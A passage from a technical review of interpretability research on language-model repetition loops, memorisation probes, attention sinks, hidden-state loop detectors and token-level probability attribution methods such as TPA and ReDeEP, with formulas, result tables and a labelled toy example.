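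To measure which tokens the attention heads promoted, they then trained a mapping from each head's output to scores for the vocabulary. They compared the score of the token that would continue the cycle with that of the most likely token that would break it. A positive result means that the head promotes the continuing token more. The table includes four heads; L4H4 is head 4 in layer 4.

| Signal | Natural loop | Induced loop |
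|---|---|---|
| L4H4 | Jumps at the second cycle, then fades | Stays strong, reaching about 0.15 |
| L9H9 | Jumps at the second cycle and is still near 0.15 at the eighth | Falls after the second cycle and is below 0 by the eighth |
| L8H12 | Settles at about 0.15 | Negative |
| L10H2 | Never above 0.05 | About 0.15 |
| Most other heads | Favour continuing, to varying degrees | Close to 0, with a few as low as −0.18 |

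The attention heads L4H4 and L9H9 contribute to both natural and induced loops. In natural loops, their contribution peaks only at the second cycle, when the context contains two copies of the sequence. The induced prompt contains two copies from the start. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop starts in another way and then activates copying once there are enough repeats. If the model recites the Gettysburg line from memory and then gets stuck repeating it, the second copy may therefore show different internal signals from the fourth.

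L8H12 and L10H2 seem useful as inputs for a classifier because each is active in only one condition, but their activity may depend on whether the prompt contains other text rather than on the source of the repetition. A natural prompt contains ordinary text before the loop, while an induced prompt contains only the loop. Mahaut and Franzon measured what the heads promoted but didn't switch them off, so their results don't show that any of the four was necessary for the loop.

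Finally, they tested how easily top-p sampling could break the loops. This method draws the next token from a set of the most likely ones whose probabilities add up to about $p$. A $p$ of 0 is the same as greedy decoding, and a $p$ of 1 allows any token. After only a few cycles, when $p$ was below 0.5, nearly all the outputs still contained repetition, but the repeated words often changed. After more cycles, induced loops mostly kept the same words even when $p$ was high. Natural loops also continued, but the repeated text varied more.

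In one pair, greedy decoding repeated a line offering a free download of *Mortal Kombat: Legacy*. The induced prompt gave the same line at every value of $p$ tested. The natural prompt was a similar line about a Justice League film, and at $p = 0.2$ the model repeated that line instead. At $p = 0.6$, it wrote an ordinary sentence about DC Comics films. Comparing outputs at different values of $p$ could therefore give a classifier extra evidence, though it would have to run the model several times.

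A repetition probe trained only on induced loops, which are easy to produce in large numbers, could miss the first cycles of a natural loop. Training it on late cycles might hide this problem, because by then the model's confidence is high in both kinds of loop and its copying heads have already been active. The probe would need to be trained on both kinds and scored separately on early and late cycles.

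These results come from small Pythia models and partly depend on model size. Pythia-70M relied on the same two heads in natural and induced loops, and showed much less difference between them. Pythia-6.9B behaved more like the 1.4-billion-parameter model, but Mahaut and Franzon ran it at reduced numerical precision on only 1,000 sentences, which they caution could have affected the measurements. They didn't test whether larger or instruction-trained models have similar condition-specific heads.

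### Different neurons in different loops

Experiments on newer models also suggest that looping has no single signature. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* studied four models in the Gemma 4 family, which often loop when asked for long lists. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, got most of the first 47 right and then answered "Volans" for the remaining 41, though it kept numbering the entries correctly.

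The experimenters ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the probability of the looping token, then changed the model's weights to suppress or reverse the most promising ones. In E2B, reversing the output of just one neuron removed the loops on the prompts used to choose it. On new prompts and random seeds, edits to all four models reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 outputs, mostly because of improvements in two of the models. In the 26-billion-parameter model, the chosen edit did no better than random edits of the same size.

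The neuron rankings were unstable. When the researchers ranked neurons separately for several loops from the same prompt, the correlation between rankings averaged only 0.06 for the E4B model and 0.12 for the 31-billion-parameter one. A classifier that monitored a short list of neurons chosen from one loop could therefore easily miss the next. A probe that combines many activations might work better, since it doesn't depend on the same neurons being important each time. The layer with the strongest signal was also not always the best place to intervene. In E2B, the looping token was easiest to trace to layers 13 to 15, but the edits that worked were in layers 10 and 12.

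### How reasoning models get stuck

Reasoning models can begin to loop long before they repeat themselves word for word. *Circular Reasoning* tested models on 700 problems designed to cause loops, including long division and logical paradoxes. It distinguishes numerical loops, in which digits repeat, from statement loops, in which the model repeats sentences. Numerical loops appeared in every kind of model, but statement loops were much more common in reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had statement loops in 45% of its responses, compared with less than 1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

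To study how statement loops begin, the researchers averaged the final-layer hidden states over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters. The model began to cycle through the same few clusters while its wording was still changing. Just before exact repetition began, words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually common and received more attention, as the model kept abandoning one attempt and starting another.

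Pipis and colleagues offer an explanation for why a model would do this. Suppose that the next step in a proof is hard to identify, while going back to an earlier step is easy. In the training examples, the writer takes the correct step with probability $1-p$ and goes back with probability $p$. If the model can't tell the correct step from $n-1$ wrong ones, the best it can do is divide the probability among all $n$, giving each

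$$\frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the correct step has probability 0.14 and going back has probability 0.3, so greedy decoding would go back every time, even though the training examples usually moved forward. Pipis and colleagues found this kind of loop in small models trained to find paths through a branching graph.

They also found evidence for it in real models. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its responses to harder competition problems, compared with 13% for easier ones. On a problem about pairing letters into words, it kept restating that each word was a sorted pair, then got stuck repeating that sentence word for word. When the researchers gave the text from just before this final loop to OpenThinker3's teacher model, QwQ-32B, it continued without looping, so the text alone was not enough to make every model loop. The smaller model's failure to find a next step also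 mattered, and copying heads may have become important only after the exact repetition began.

### Detecting reasoning loops from hidden states

Once a reasoning model is in a loop, the loop is easy to detect from its hidden states. Linear classifiers in *Circular Reasoning* separated looping from normal states with at least 99% accuracy on two models. *Word Salad Chopper* (2025) found a distinguishable pattern in the hidden states at the blank line that ends each chunk of reasoning, and used it to cut off the repetition and have the model generate again from there. This pattern is not evidence that the models are aware of their loops, although the paper calls them "self-aware".

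Predicting a loop is harder. *Circular Reasoning* applies its linear classifier to the average hidden state of each sentence, giving a score $x_i$ for sentence $i$. It then adds up evidence over time with a method called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum):

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

The researchers set $r$ to the average score in normal responses. A single unusual sentence has little lasting effect, because the total $S_i$ falls again when the next scores are below $r$. The method raises an alarm only if $S_i$ stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

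On eight models, this method gave an alarm before exact repetition in 64% to 76% of looping responses, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also gave a false alarm on 24% to 34% of normal responses. Without the requirement for several high scores in a row, it detected 72% to 86% of loops early but gave a false alarm on 40% to 62% of normal responses.

The table compares some of these results with those of De Negri and colleagues, who tested simple probes on three instruction-trained models rather than reasoning models. They set their threshold to allow false alarms on about 5% of normal responses.

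| Model | Early alarms on looping responses | False alarms on normal responses | First alarm relative to the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Circular Reasoning*: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74% | 24% | 1,664 tokens before (average) |
| *Circular Reasoning*: Qwen3-8B | 64% | 30% | 1,815 tokens before (average) |
| *Circular Reasoning*: gpt-oss-20B | 76% | 32% | 1,751 tokens before (average) |
| De Negri and colleagues: Apertus-8B | 66% | 5.6% | 172 tokens before (median) |
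| De Negri and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 5.4% | 137 tokens before (median) |
| De Negri and colleagues: Mistral-7B | 26% | 5.2% | 108 tokens after (median) |

The longer warnings in the first three rows don't necessarily mean a better detector. A detector that often gives false alarms will give some alarms by chance early in responses that later loop, and these count as successful predictions with a long lead. De Negri and colleagues measured this effect with random alarms. Of the looping responses that these alarms flagged, 17% to 34% were flagged before the loop began. *Circular Reasoning* compares its method mainly with a version that doesn't require several high scores in a row, so it is hard to tell how much of the method's lead time is due to chance.

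False alarms would also be a bigger problem in ordinary use than in the test sets in *Circular Reasoning*, where half the responses looped. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had statement loops in only 6% of its responses to a set of graduate-level exam questions. If the detector performed equally well on these, it would give about five false alarms for every correct early warning. This might be acceptable if an alarm only triggered a quick check, but not if it stopped the response.

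When De Negri and colleagues tested their probes on two sources of prompts left out of training, early alarms fell to 20% of loops for Llama and 12% for Mistral. The probes also gave more alarms as normal responses got longer. Loops in Apertus and Llama usually began after a normal response would have ended, so the probes may have been partly detecting length. The researchers also retrained the layers below each probe to make the signal easier to read. This more than doubled the share of tokens flagged just before a loop, but barely changed how often the first alarm came early. Many of the extra flags were far from the loop, and the retrained version requires a second run through part of the model.

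One can also detect repeated ideas from the text. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes PUMA, which uses a small text encoder to find redundant reasoning steps and then checks whether the model can safely stop. A hidden-state detector for reasoning loops would have to outperform this kind of method too.

An early-warning probe also has a different purpose from a source classifier. De Negri and colleagues trained their probes to respond from 256 tokens before the loop, when the model had not yet produced any of the copies that would sustain it. Those tokens might have come from the prompt or from training data, and labelling them "repetition" would be wrong. A source classifier would need a separate label for the tokens leading up to a loop, or would have to use the "repetition" label only after the model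 had begun to copy.

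## Experiments in which memorisation and repetition interact

Most of the studies so far looked for memorised text or for repetition, but not for both in the same model. In the December 2024 preprint *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, Slonski trained a separate probe for each on Pythia-1B and measured how each score changed when the text was both memorised and repeated. A token can score high on both probes. This is the closest published work to a combined classifier, and nobody seems to have replicated it directly since.

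### How the probes learned their labels

Slonski collected 100 passages that Pythia-1B predicted with very high confidence, including speeches, Bible passages, licences and nursery rhymes. He matched each with a passage of similar style and length that the model had not memorised. He used at most 100 tokens from each passage. Where a word was split into several tokens, he kept only the last, because at the earlier tokens the model is just completing the word. This left 10,000 tokens, half of them memorised.

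He then ranked the model's activations by Cohen's $d$, which measures how far apart two groups are relative to their spread:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_m - \bar a_u}{s}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{(n_m-1)\,s_m^2 + (n_u-1)\,s_u^2}{n_m+n_u-2}$$

$\bar a_m$ and $\bar a_u$ are an activation's averages on memorised and unmemorised tokens, $s_m$ and $s_u$ are its standard deviations, $n_m$ and $n_u$ are the numbers of tokens, and $s$ combines the two standard deviations into one. Slonski treated a $d$ of 1 as effective separation. That is a low standard for a detector, because if both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold classifies only about 69% of tokens correctly at $d = 1$. Reaching 99% requires a $d$ of about 4.7. One neuron in the FFN of layer 10 reached 99% accuracy. Its activation was low on the opening of the Gettysburg Address and high on an unmemorised speech.

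A neuron that separates these groups might respond to any predictable text, so Slonski added examples of repetition, factual recall and pattern matching, labelled them "not memorised", and looked for a neuron that still separated memorised text from the rest. He chose neuron 1857, also in layer 10, and ran the model on 200,000 documents containing about 400 million tokens. He labelled runs of at least ten tokens as memorised or unmemorised according to which side of its threshold the neuron stayed on. He then trained the probes on a million tokens of each kind.

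### What the 99.9% accuracy measures

The memorisation probes were 99.9% accurate on test tokens whose labels also came from neuron 1857, so this figure largely measures how often the probes agree with the neuron. If the neuron mislabelled some type of text, a probe that made the same mistakes would be scored as correct. The ten-token rule also removed many borderline cases.

The probes' accuracy was already very high at layer 3, well before layer 10, so they weren't simply reading the neuron's output. They could, however, have been detecting the type of text, because the memorised tokens came mostly from books, speeches, licences and disclaimers, while the unmemorised ones could come from anything. Slonski warns that a probe could exploit this difference.

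He also examined 1,000 sequences that the probe labelled memorised although the model predicted them badly, with an average loss ($-\log p$ for each correct token) above 2. About 79% were reused templates with a few unpredictable details, such as names. Another 18% were calls to action and disclaimers that he didn't consider truly memorised. The labelling activations had also classified all of these sequences as memorised, so the probes had reproduced the neuron's mistakes.

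To reduce these errors, Slonski trained another probe with graded labels for the tokens that the neuron had marked as memorised:

$$\text{label} = \left(1 - \frac{\min(\text{loss},\, 2)}{2}\right)^2$$

The average score fell from 0.91 to 0.27 for the misclassified tokens, but only from 0.94 to 0.82 for correctly classified memorised tokens. The new probe did better partly because its labels included how well the model predicted each token, though that measure alone can't separate recitation from other predictable text.

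In the better test, accuracy stayed close to 100% on a curated set whose memorised and unmemorised passages were of the same kinds. The labels for this set came from checking what the model could predict rather than from neuron 1857, so the probe had learned more than how to match the neuron. But Slonski doesn't say whether the curated passages were separate from those he used to choose the neuron.

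Matching passages by style also leaves other differences that a probe can detect. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, measured this problem with seven memorised passages and a paraphrase of each. They trained a probe on six pairs and tested it on the seventh, then subtracted the accuracy of a probe for distinguishing two sets of paraphrases, neither memorised. On Pythia-1B, the model Slonski used, the difference averaged 27 percentage points across the layers.

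Even this gap isn't all due to memorisation. Rupa and Andy found an average gap of 32 points in Pythia-70M and 19 points in a copy with random weights, which can't have memorised anything. More than half of the trained model's average gap could therefore come from differences between the texts. The random copy's gap disappeared by the last layer, while the trained model's peaked at layer 4, so training did contribute to the gap. Slonski's near-perfect accuracy has no comparable baseline, so it's hard to know how much of it reflects memorisation.

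### Copies placed before a memorised speech

Slonski put different texts in front of speeches that the model had memorised. The model read the whole text without generating anything, and the probes scored the first 20 usable tokens of the speech on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the average scores. Layer 15 is the last layer.

| Text before the speech | Memorisation, layer 3 | Memorisation, layer 15 | Repetition, layer 15 | Loss |
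|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 98.6 | 2.5 | 0.15 |
| Five unmemorised speeches | 73.5 | 99.5 | Not reported | 0.17 |
| Five versions rewritten with synonyms | 32.8 | 47.2 | 44.6 | 0.92 |
| Five exact copies | 9.6 | 40.8 | 100 | Not reported |

When five exact copies came before the text, the memorisation score in the last layer fell from 98.6 to 40.8 and the repetition score rose from 2.5 to 100. Five unrelated speeches had almost no effect, so the extra text alone didn't cause the drop. Slonski describes a "tug-of-war" between the two mechanisms and infers that the model tends to use repetition over memorisation. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) steers models between copying and recall, and similarly finds that copying is easier to induce.

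Some of this drop could come from how Slonski chose his labelling neuron. He wanted one that labelled repeated text as not memorised, so a probe trained on its labels should give lower memorisation scores when text repeats, whether or not the model is still using its memory.

The loss is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the probes. After five rewritten versions, it rose from 0.15 to 0.92, so the typical probability of each correct token fell from 86% to 40%. The model could still have recited the speech, but the different words in the rewritten versions evidently made it less likely to predict the original ones. The altered speech with "eight" instead of "seven" is a similar test. With exact copies, memory and copying both make the same words more likely, so even if Slonski had reported the loss, it wouldn't have shown which one the model used.

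Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason why even rewritten versions raised the repetition score. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, they found that some induction heads copy whole words or phrases by meaning, in parallel with heads that copy individual tokens. When they switched off the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied verbatim. Slonski's probe may be responding to both kinds of copying. He reports that it also detects a blog post's title repeated inside a web address, which a search for exact matches would miss.

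The roughly equal scores after the rewritten versions are averages, so they don't necessarily mean that the model relied equally on memory and repetition for each token. Some speeches could have scored high on memorisation and others on repetition. Slonski notes that sequences with strong initial memorisation scores sometimes kept them.

All the copies in this experiment were in the prompt. The repetition probe therefore detects copying from earlier text and can't distinguish text pasted into the prompt from the model repeating its own output. Pythia-1B processes the same tokens and computes the same hidden states for what follows whether a user pasted in five copies of the Gettysburg Address or the model wrote them itself. Chat models receive markers that separate the user's text from the model's, so their hidden states could differ, but Slonski didn't test a chat model.

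### False signals of memory

The remaining score of 40.8 could mean that the model was still partly using its memory, or it could be an effect of memorised text earlier in the prompt. When Slonski put five memorised speeches before one that the model had not memorised, the new speech's memorisation score over its first 20 tokens rose from 0.2 to 52.0 at layer 9 and from 0 to 25.1 at the last layer. The score then typically fell to zero. The model's predictions hardly changed, so the higher scores didn't mean that it was reciting anything.

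Exact copies of a memorised speech could have the same effect, because the first copy is memorised text. Slonski therefore says he can't conclude that memory still plays a role when repetition is at its maximum. Five copies of an unmemorised speech would be a useful control. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) uses this kind of comparison in its test for memorisation, setting the threshold with matched texts that were not in the training data. Copying or predictability raises the scores of those texts too, so the threshold rises and the test does not detect memorisation.

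Labelling a text in the prompt can also raise its memorisation score, although the effect mostly disappears in later layers. When Slonski introduced an unmemorised speech as a passage from the Bible, the score rose from 53.9 to 85.9 at layer 0 but was only 2.2 at the last layer. A probe on an early layer may therefore be responding to how the prompt describes the text.

Slonski also found the opposite problem when he inserted a full stop between every two words of the memorised speeches. The probe could still detect memorisation, but the model became much worse at predicting the next word. In one passage, a full stop before the word "blood" lowered its probability from about 100% to 50%, with "sweat" getting the other 50%. So the probe may be detecting that the model recognises a passage, whether or not it predicts the next word from memory.

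Some methods treat repetition as a sign of memorisation. *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (2026) describes one such test, which language-model agents proposed. It counts repeated phrases within a model's output, on the theory that memorised training examples lead to more of them. Output that loops on one sentence would also score high, even if that sentence was never in the training data.

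### A shared signal of certainty

Memorised and repeated text are both easy for the model to predict. Slonski found an activation that, from layer 4 on, was lower when the model was more certain of the next token. He calls it neuron 1668, although it is one dimension of the residual stream rather than a neuron in an FFN. At layer 13, its correlation with the probability of the model's top prediction was about −0.7. Both memorised and repeated tokens had low values, as did other predictable tokens, such as those that complete a word.

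This activation could easily mislead a source classifier. A probe trained to separate memorised speeches from ordinary prose could do well by detecting the model's certainty, and would then label a loop as memorised. Adding repeated text to the training data as a separate class would favour a probe that uses some other signal. Slonski did something similar when he chose neuron 1857, but the labels for his training tokens still depended on how little that one neuron's activation varied with certainty.

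Some neurons adjust the model's final confidence, so it isn't a pure measure of memorisation or repetition. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* found neurons in the final layer that make the model less confident on repeated sequences. The paper interprets this as a hedge against being confidently wrong. Probabilities in the loops described earlier still became very high, so these neurons evidently don't cancel the effect of repetition.

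### Suppressing recitation and copying

Slonski then used the probes to change the model's activations and see whether this stopped it from reciting or repeating text. If $a$ is an activation vector and $\hat w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the change is

$$a' = a - \alpha\,(a \cdot \hat w)^2\,\hat w$$

The term $a \cdot \hat w$ measures how far the activations extend along the probe's direction. Squaring it makes the change much larger for tokens with strong signals than for those with weak ones. An automated search chose the strength $\alpha$ for different layers and activation types. The goal was to raise the loss on memorised text to match the loss on unmemorised text, without changing the latter.

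The chosen settings did almost exactly that on the curated passages. In Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, the model's top prediction after "one day live in a" changed from "nation" to "house" (22%), followed by "place" (11%). Both are sensible continuations, so the intervention hadn't simply broken the model. Repetition was harder to suppress. The loss on repeated text rose from nearly zero to about three. Some ordinary text also became harder to predict, which Slonski attributes to the names and common phrases repeated in that text.

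Slonski takes these results as evidence that the probes found features that cause recitation and copying, but the test is weaker than it looks. The search was designed to produce this pattern of losses, and he doesn't say whether the search and the final test used different passages. He also doesn't report what happens with random directions of the same strength. The stable predictions on unmemorised text are only partly reassuring, because squaring the signal means the intervention barely affects text where the signal is weak.

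The formula can also push the signal past zero. If $a \cdot \hat w$ is 5, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 reduces it to 0, but an $\alpha$ of 1 changes it to −20. A large enough push could stop recitation by putting the model in an unusual state, even if the model doesn't normally use this direction to recite.

Rupa and Andy tried a gentler intervention. In layer 4 of Pythia-70M, they removed only the part of the hidden state that lay along their probe's direction:

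$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

This lowered the gap between memorised and control text at that layer from 64 to 16 percentage points, but the model kept reciting. The typical probability of each recited token fell by at most 11%. Later layers partly rebuilt the signal. Rupa and Andy conclude that the direction their probe reads is separate from the mechanism that recites the text.

This suggests that the signal a good memorisation probe detects may not be the cause of recitation. It doesn't refute Slonski's result, because he changed several layers of a larger model and used different probes, so he may have reached components that the single-layer test missed. Where in a passage researchers intervene may also matter. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) found in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* that the components that start a recitation can also keep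 it going, but some components can only keep it going.

### Long runs of one token

In Slonski's experiment, repetition seemed to displace memory. But extreme repetition can also lead to output that looks as if it came from training data. After a very long run of one token in its context, a model may stop repeating the token and write unrelated text. Nasr and others reported in 2023 that ChatGPT sometimes revealed memorised training text after it stopped repeating. Mahaut and Franzon's study of loops doesn't cover this case because they left out cycles of a single token.

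*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, March 2025) explained the divergence through attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a lot of attention despite carrying little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, describes a common explanation for why sinks form. An attention head's weights must add up to one, so even if no earlier token is relevant, the attention has to go somewhere, and most of it goes to the sink.

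Yona and colleagues found that models create this sink in two steps. The first attention layer marks the opening token, which is the only one with no earlier tokens to attend to. Next, one or more neurons in an early FFN respond to the mark by adding very large values to that token's hidden state. Heads in later layers then give the token high attention.

A long run of identical tokens triggers the same process. In the first layer, every copy of a token has the same value vector $v$, because position affects only the queries and keys. If the head gives a share $\rho_n$ of its attention to the text before the run, and the average value vector there is $\bar u$, its output at the end of a run of $n$ copies is

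$$W_O\big[(1-\rho_n)\,v + \rho_n\,\bar u\big]$$

As the run gets longer, the fixed amount of earlier text gets a shrinking share of the attention, so $\rho_n$ approaches 0. The output then approaches $W_O v$, the output the head would produce if the token were the first and only one in the text. Yona and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for the whole model and measured the convergence in the first layer of LLaMA-2. The model therefore marks each repeated token as if it were an opening token, and many of them become sinks.

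To test this account, they set the activations of the suspected sink neurons to zero, which greatly reduced the large hidden states of both the opening token and the repeated ones. They also designed a patch that held a sink neuron at an ordinary value for every token after the first. The patch prevented the divergence in their examples and changed scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two points in each of three models. These tests support the link between sinks and divergence, but the evidence that the patch works is limited to examples, and they don't report how often it succeeds.

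The account doesn't cover every case. Some tokens didn't become sinks in LLaMA-2 even when repeated many times, and other models identified the opening token differently from LLaMA-2's first layer. Yona and colleagues also created sinks with groups of different tokens, so a filter that detects only exact repetition wouldn't prevent the problem.

Later studies support parts of the mechanism. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, forced the 16th token of ordinary texts to attend only to itself. The share of heads in which it was a sink rose from 0–4% to 15–84%, depending on the model. Changing how the model encoded the first token's position had much less effect. This suggests that the first token becomes a sink largely because its attention output contains no other token's values, which is also true of identical tokens. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026)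 found that every position behaved much like a sink in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM when the input was one repeated token.

The effect is much weaker in Pythia-1B, the model that Slonski used. Kiya and colleagues gave models 64-token sequences made of one repeated token, with a single different token near the beginning. The first token was a sink in 69% to 80% of the heads in Llama-3.2-3B, but in less than 1% of those in Pythia-1B. Slonski's repetition scores also came from repeated passages rather than runs of one token, so sinks are unlikely to explain them.

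### The unexplained link to training data

Attention sinks may explain why a model stops repeating, but not why it then recites training text. Yona and colleagues say this link "remains unclear". Perhaps a model that treats repeated tokens as the start of a text begins a new document, much as it would with no prompt. That would explain why the new text is unrelated to the prompt, but not why it comes from training data, since a model can begin a document without reciting one.

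Their own evidence of leaked training data is limited. They couldn't check the LLaMA models' output against the training data, which isn't public, so they gave an example from Pythia-12B, which was trained on public data. After a run of one repeated token, the model wrote a short explanation of 3D printing. A web page in the training data explains the same process in different words. This might be a loose form of recall, but the model could have learned the same facts from many other pages. By Worledge and colleagues' distinction, the web page at most corroborates the output, without showing what the model used to write it.

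Another of their examples shows that the source of an output could change quickly. LLaMA-1 repeated a single word, then wrote a few sentences about the United States in the 19th century, and then began repeating those sentences. The first words continued a pattern in the prompt, the new sentences may have drawn on training data, and the later copies repeated the model's own text, so a single label for the whole response would be wrong about most of it.

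Slonski didn't test his probes on text like this, and they might not work on it. The sink neurons make some hidden states far larger than those in ordinary text, which could push a linear probe's score to an extreme even when the token came from neither memory nor copying. The memorisation score could also be misleading just after the divergence, since earlier text can affect it for about 20 tokens in Slonski's experiments.

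## Dividing a token's probability among prompt, earlier output and weights

Because the source of an output can change within a few sentences, a source classifier would have to label each token separately. One published method, TPA, divides each token's probability among seven parts of the computation, including the retrieved documents, the model's earlier output and the FFNs. The seven numbers always add up to the token's probability, but they don't directly show where the token came from, because most of the rules for dividing the total are choices that could have been made differently.

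### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

TPA builds on the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. A model normally applies its unembedding matrix only to the final hidden state. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden state after an earlier layer $l$, which gives a provisional prediction:

$$q(h^l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h^l)\big)$$

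LayerNorm is the rescaling step the model normally applies just before the unembedding matrix. Suppose a model has written "Four score and". If the lens ranks "ten" first at layer 12 and "seven" first from layer 20 on, that suggests the layers in between supplied "seven".

The lens shows only what the unembedding matrix can decode, so it can miss information in an early layer that a later layer will turn into "seven". A variant called the tuned lens is meant to reduce this problem by training a small correction for each layer.

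### ReDeEP's two scores

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to detect hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation. They count a statement as a hallucination if the retrieved documents contradict or don't support it, even though the documents are accurate and relevant. They suspected that a model hallucinates when it relies too little on the documents and too much on its memory, so they designed a score for each kind of reliance.

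The external context score belongs to one attention head. It takes the set $I$ of document tokens that get the most attention from the head (the top 10%), averages their final-layer hidden states, and compares the average with the final-layer hidden state at the current position $n$:

$$E = \cos\left(\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j \in I} h_j^L,\; h_n^L\right)$$

The parametric knowledge score belongs to one FFN. It measures how much the FFN changes the provisional prediction:

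$$K^l = \mathrm{JSD}\big(q(h_{\text{mid}}^l),\, q(h^l)\big)$$

Here $h_{\text{mid}}^l$ is the hidden state between the layer's attention and its FFN. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores in faithful responses than in hallucinated ones. The FFNs in later layers had higher parametric scores in hallucinated responses. Sun and colleagues then added noise to the attention of heads that tend to copy, and separately amplified the late FFNs. Each change affected the model's loss on faithful responses more than the same change to other components. To detect hallucinations, ReDeEP adds up the parametric scores of selected FFNs and subtracts the context scores of selected heads, using weights from a regression.

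Both scores measure a token's source only indirectly. The context score is the similarity between the attended text and the output, so it could be high even if the model recalled an answer that the document also contained. The parametric score does not depend on which token the FFN promoted. If a head copies "eight" from an altered Gettysburg Address and an FFN then makes "eight" more probable, the parametric score goes up, even though the word came from the prompt. Sun and colleagues call the scores proxies that may not be exact.

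Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *LLM Microscope* that the parametric score depends on more than which source the model uses. They asked six models questions without any document, then trained classifiers on the parametric scores from every layer to predict whether each answer was correct. The AUC was 0.72 to 0.77 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, but only 0.54 to 0.56 on the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU. Because the models had no document, their use of one can't explain why the scores differed between right and wrong answers on TriviaQA. Perhaps the scores differed because they depend on how familiar the question is.

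Features from the logit lens, such as the rank of the chosen token at each layer, predicted correctness better on nearly every model, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU. The most useful features described the model's certainty at the final layer. The tuned lens did no better than the logit lens.

The same study gave four of the models a correct document, one with the right answer replaced by a wrong one, or an irrelevant one. It then subtracted a rescaled parametric score from the context score. The result was higher for the correct document than for the altered one in 79% of questions on average, and higher than for the irrelevant one in 84%, where chance would be 50%. Models may rely less on a document that contradicts what they learned in training. They still answered 30% to 36% of questions correctly when given altered documents. But the combined score could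 equally reflect agreement between the document and the model's memory, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### From changes in probability to seven shares

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, start from the probability of the token that the model actually wrote. Their version of the lens leaves out LayerNorm and reads the probability of that one token, $y$:

$$\Phi(h, y) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h)_y$$

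They take this reading before and after each component and count the change as the component's contribution. For layer $l$,

$$\Delta P_{\text{att}}^l = \Phi(h_{\text{mid}}^l, y) - \Phi(h^{l-1}, y), \qquad \Delta P_{\text{ffn}}^l = \Phi(h^l, y) - \Phi(h_{\text{mid}}^l, y)$$

Two more terms complete the account. One is the reading from the initial embedding $h^0$, the vector for the current token before the first layer. The other is the change that the final LayerNorm makes, $\Delta P_{\text{LN}} = P(y) - \Phi(h^L, y)$, where $P(y)$ is the model's actual output probability. In the sum, every intermediate reading appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel:

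$$P(y) = \Phi(h^0, y) + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(\Delta P_{\text{att}}^l + \Delta P_{\text{ffn}}^l\big) + \Delta P_{\text{LN}}$$

The attention terms still need dividing, because the heads read from different parts of the context. Lu and colleagues first divide each layer's term among its heads. They calculate how much head $i$ adds to the token's score before the softmax, $\Delta z_i$, and give the head

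$$\Delta P_i = \Delta P_{\text{att}}^l \cdot \frac{e^{\Delta z_i}}{\sum_j e^{\Delta z_j}}$$

They then divide each head's amount among four groups of tokens in proportion to its attention weights: the query, the retrieved documents, the model's earlier output and the current token, which is the last one in the text so far. After the first step, the current token is also model output. With the FFNs, the initial embedding and LayerNorm, this makes seven shares.

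### One token, worked through

A toy model has two layers with two heads each. A user gives it the Gettysburg Address and asks how the speech begins. The model has written "Four score and", and its next token is "seven". All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Point of reading | Probability of "seven" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Initial embedding of "and" | 0.01 | +0.01 |
| After attention in layer 1 | 0.11 | +0.10 |
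| After the FFN in layer 1 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| After attention in layer 2 | 0.46 | +0.40 |
| After the FFN in layer 2 | 0.71 | +0.25 |
| After the final LayerNorm | 0.90 | +0.19 |

The first FFN's term is negative because this FFN lowers the probability, perhaps because it promotes "ten". The terms for the two FFNs add up to $-0.05 + 0.25 = 0.20$.

In layer 1, both heads add the same amount to the score of "seven", so each gets half of 0.10. In layer 2, head A adds 1.1 and head B adds nothing. Since $e^{1.1}$ is about 3 and $e^0$ is 1, head A gets three quarters of 0.40 and head B gets a quarter. The next table splits these amounts according to attention weight, with the weights in brackets.

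| Head | Amount | Query | Document | Earlier output | Current token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, A | 0.05 | 0.02 (40%) | 0.01 (20%) | 0.01 (20%) | 0.01 (20%) |
| Layer 1, B | 0.05 | 0.01 (20%) | 0.01 (20%) | 0.01 (20%) | 0.02 (40%) |
| Layer 2, A | 0.30 | 0.03 (10%) | 0.21 (70%) | 0.03 (10%) | 0.03 (10%) |
| Layer 2, B | 0.10 | 0.06 (60%) | 0.02 (20%) | 0.01 (10%) | 0.01 (10%) |
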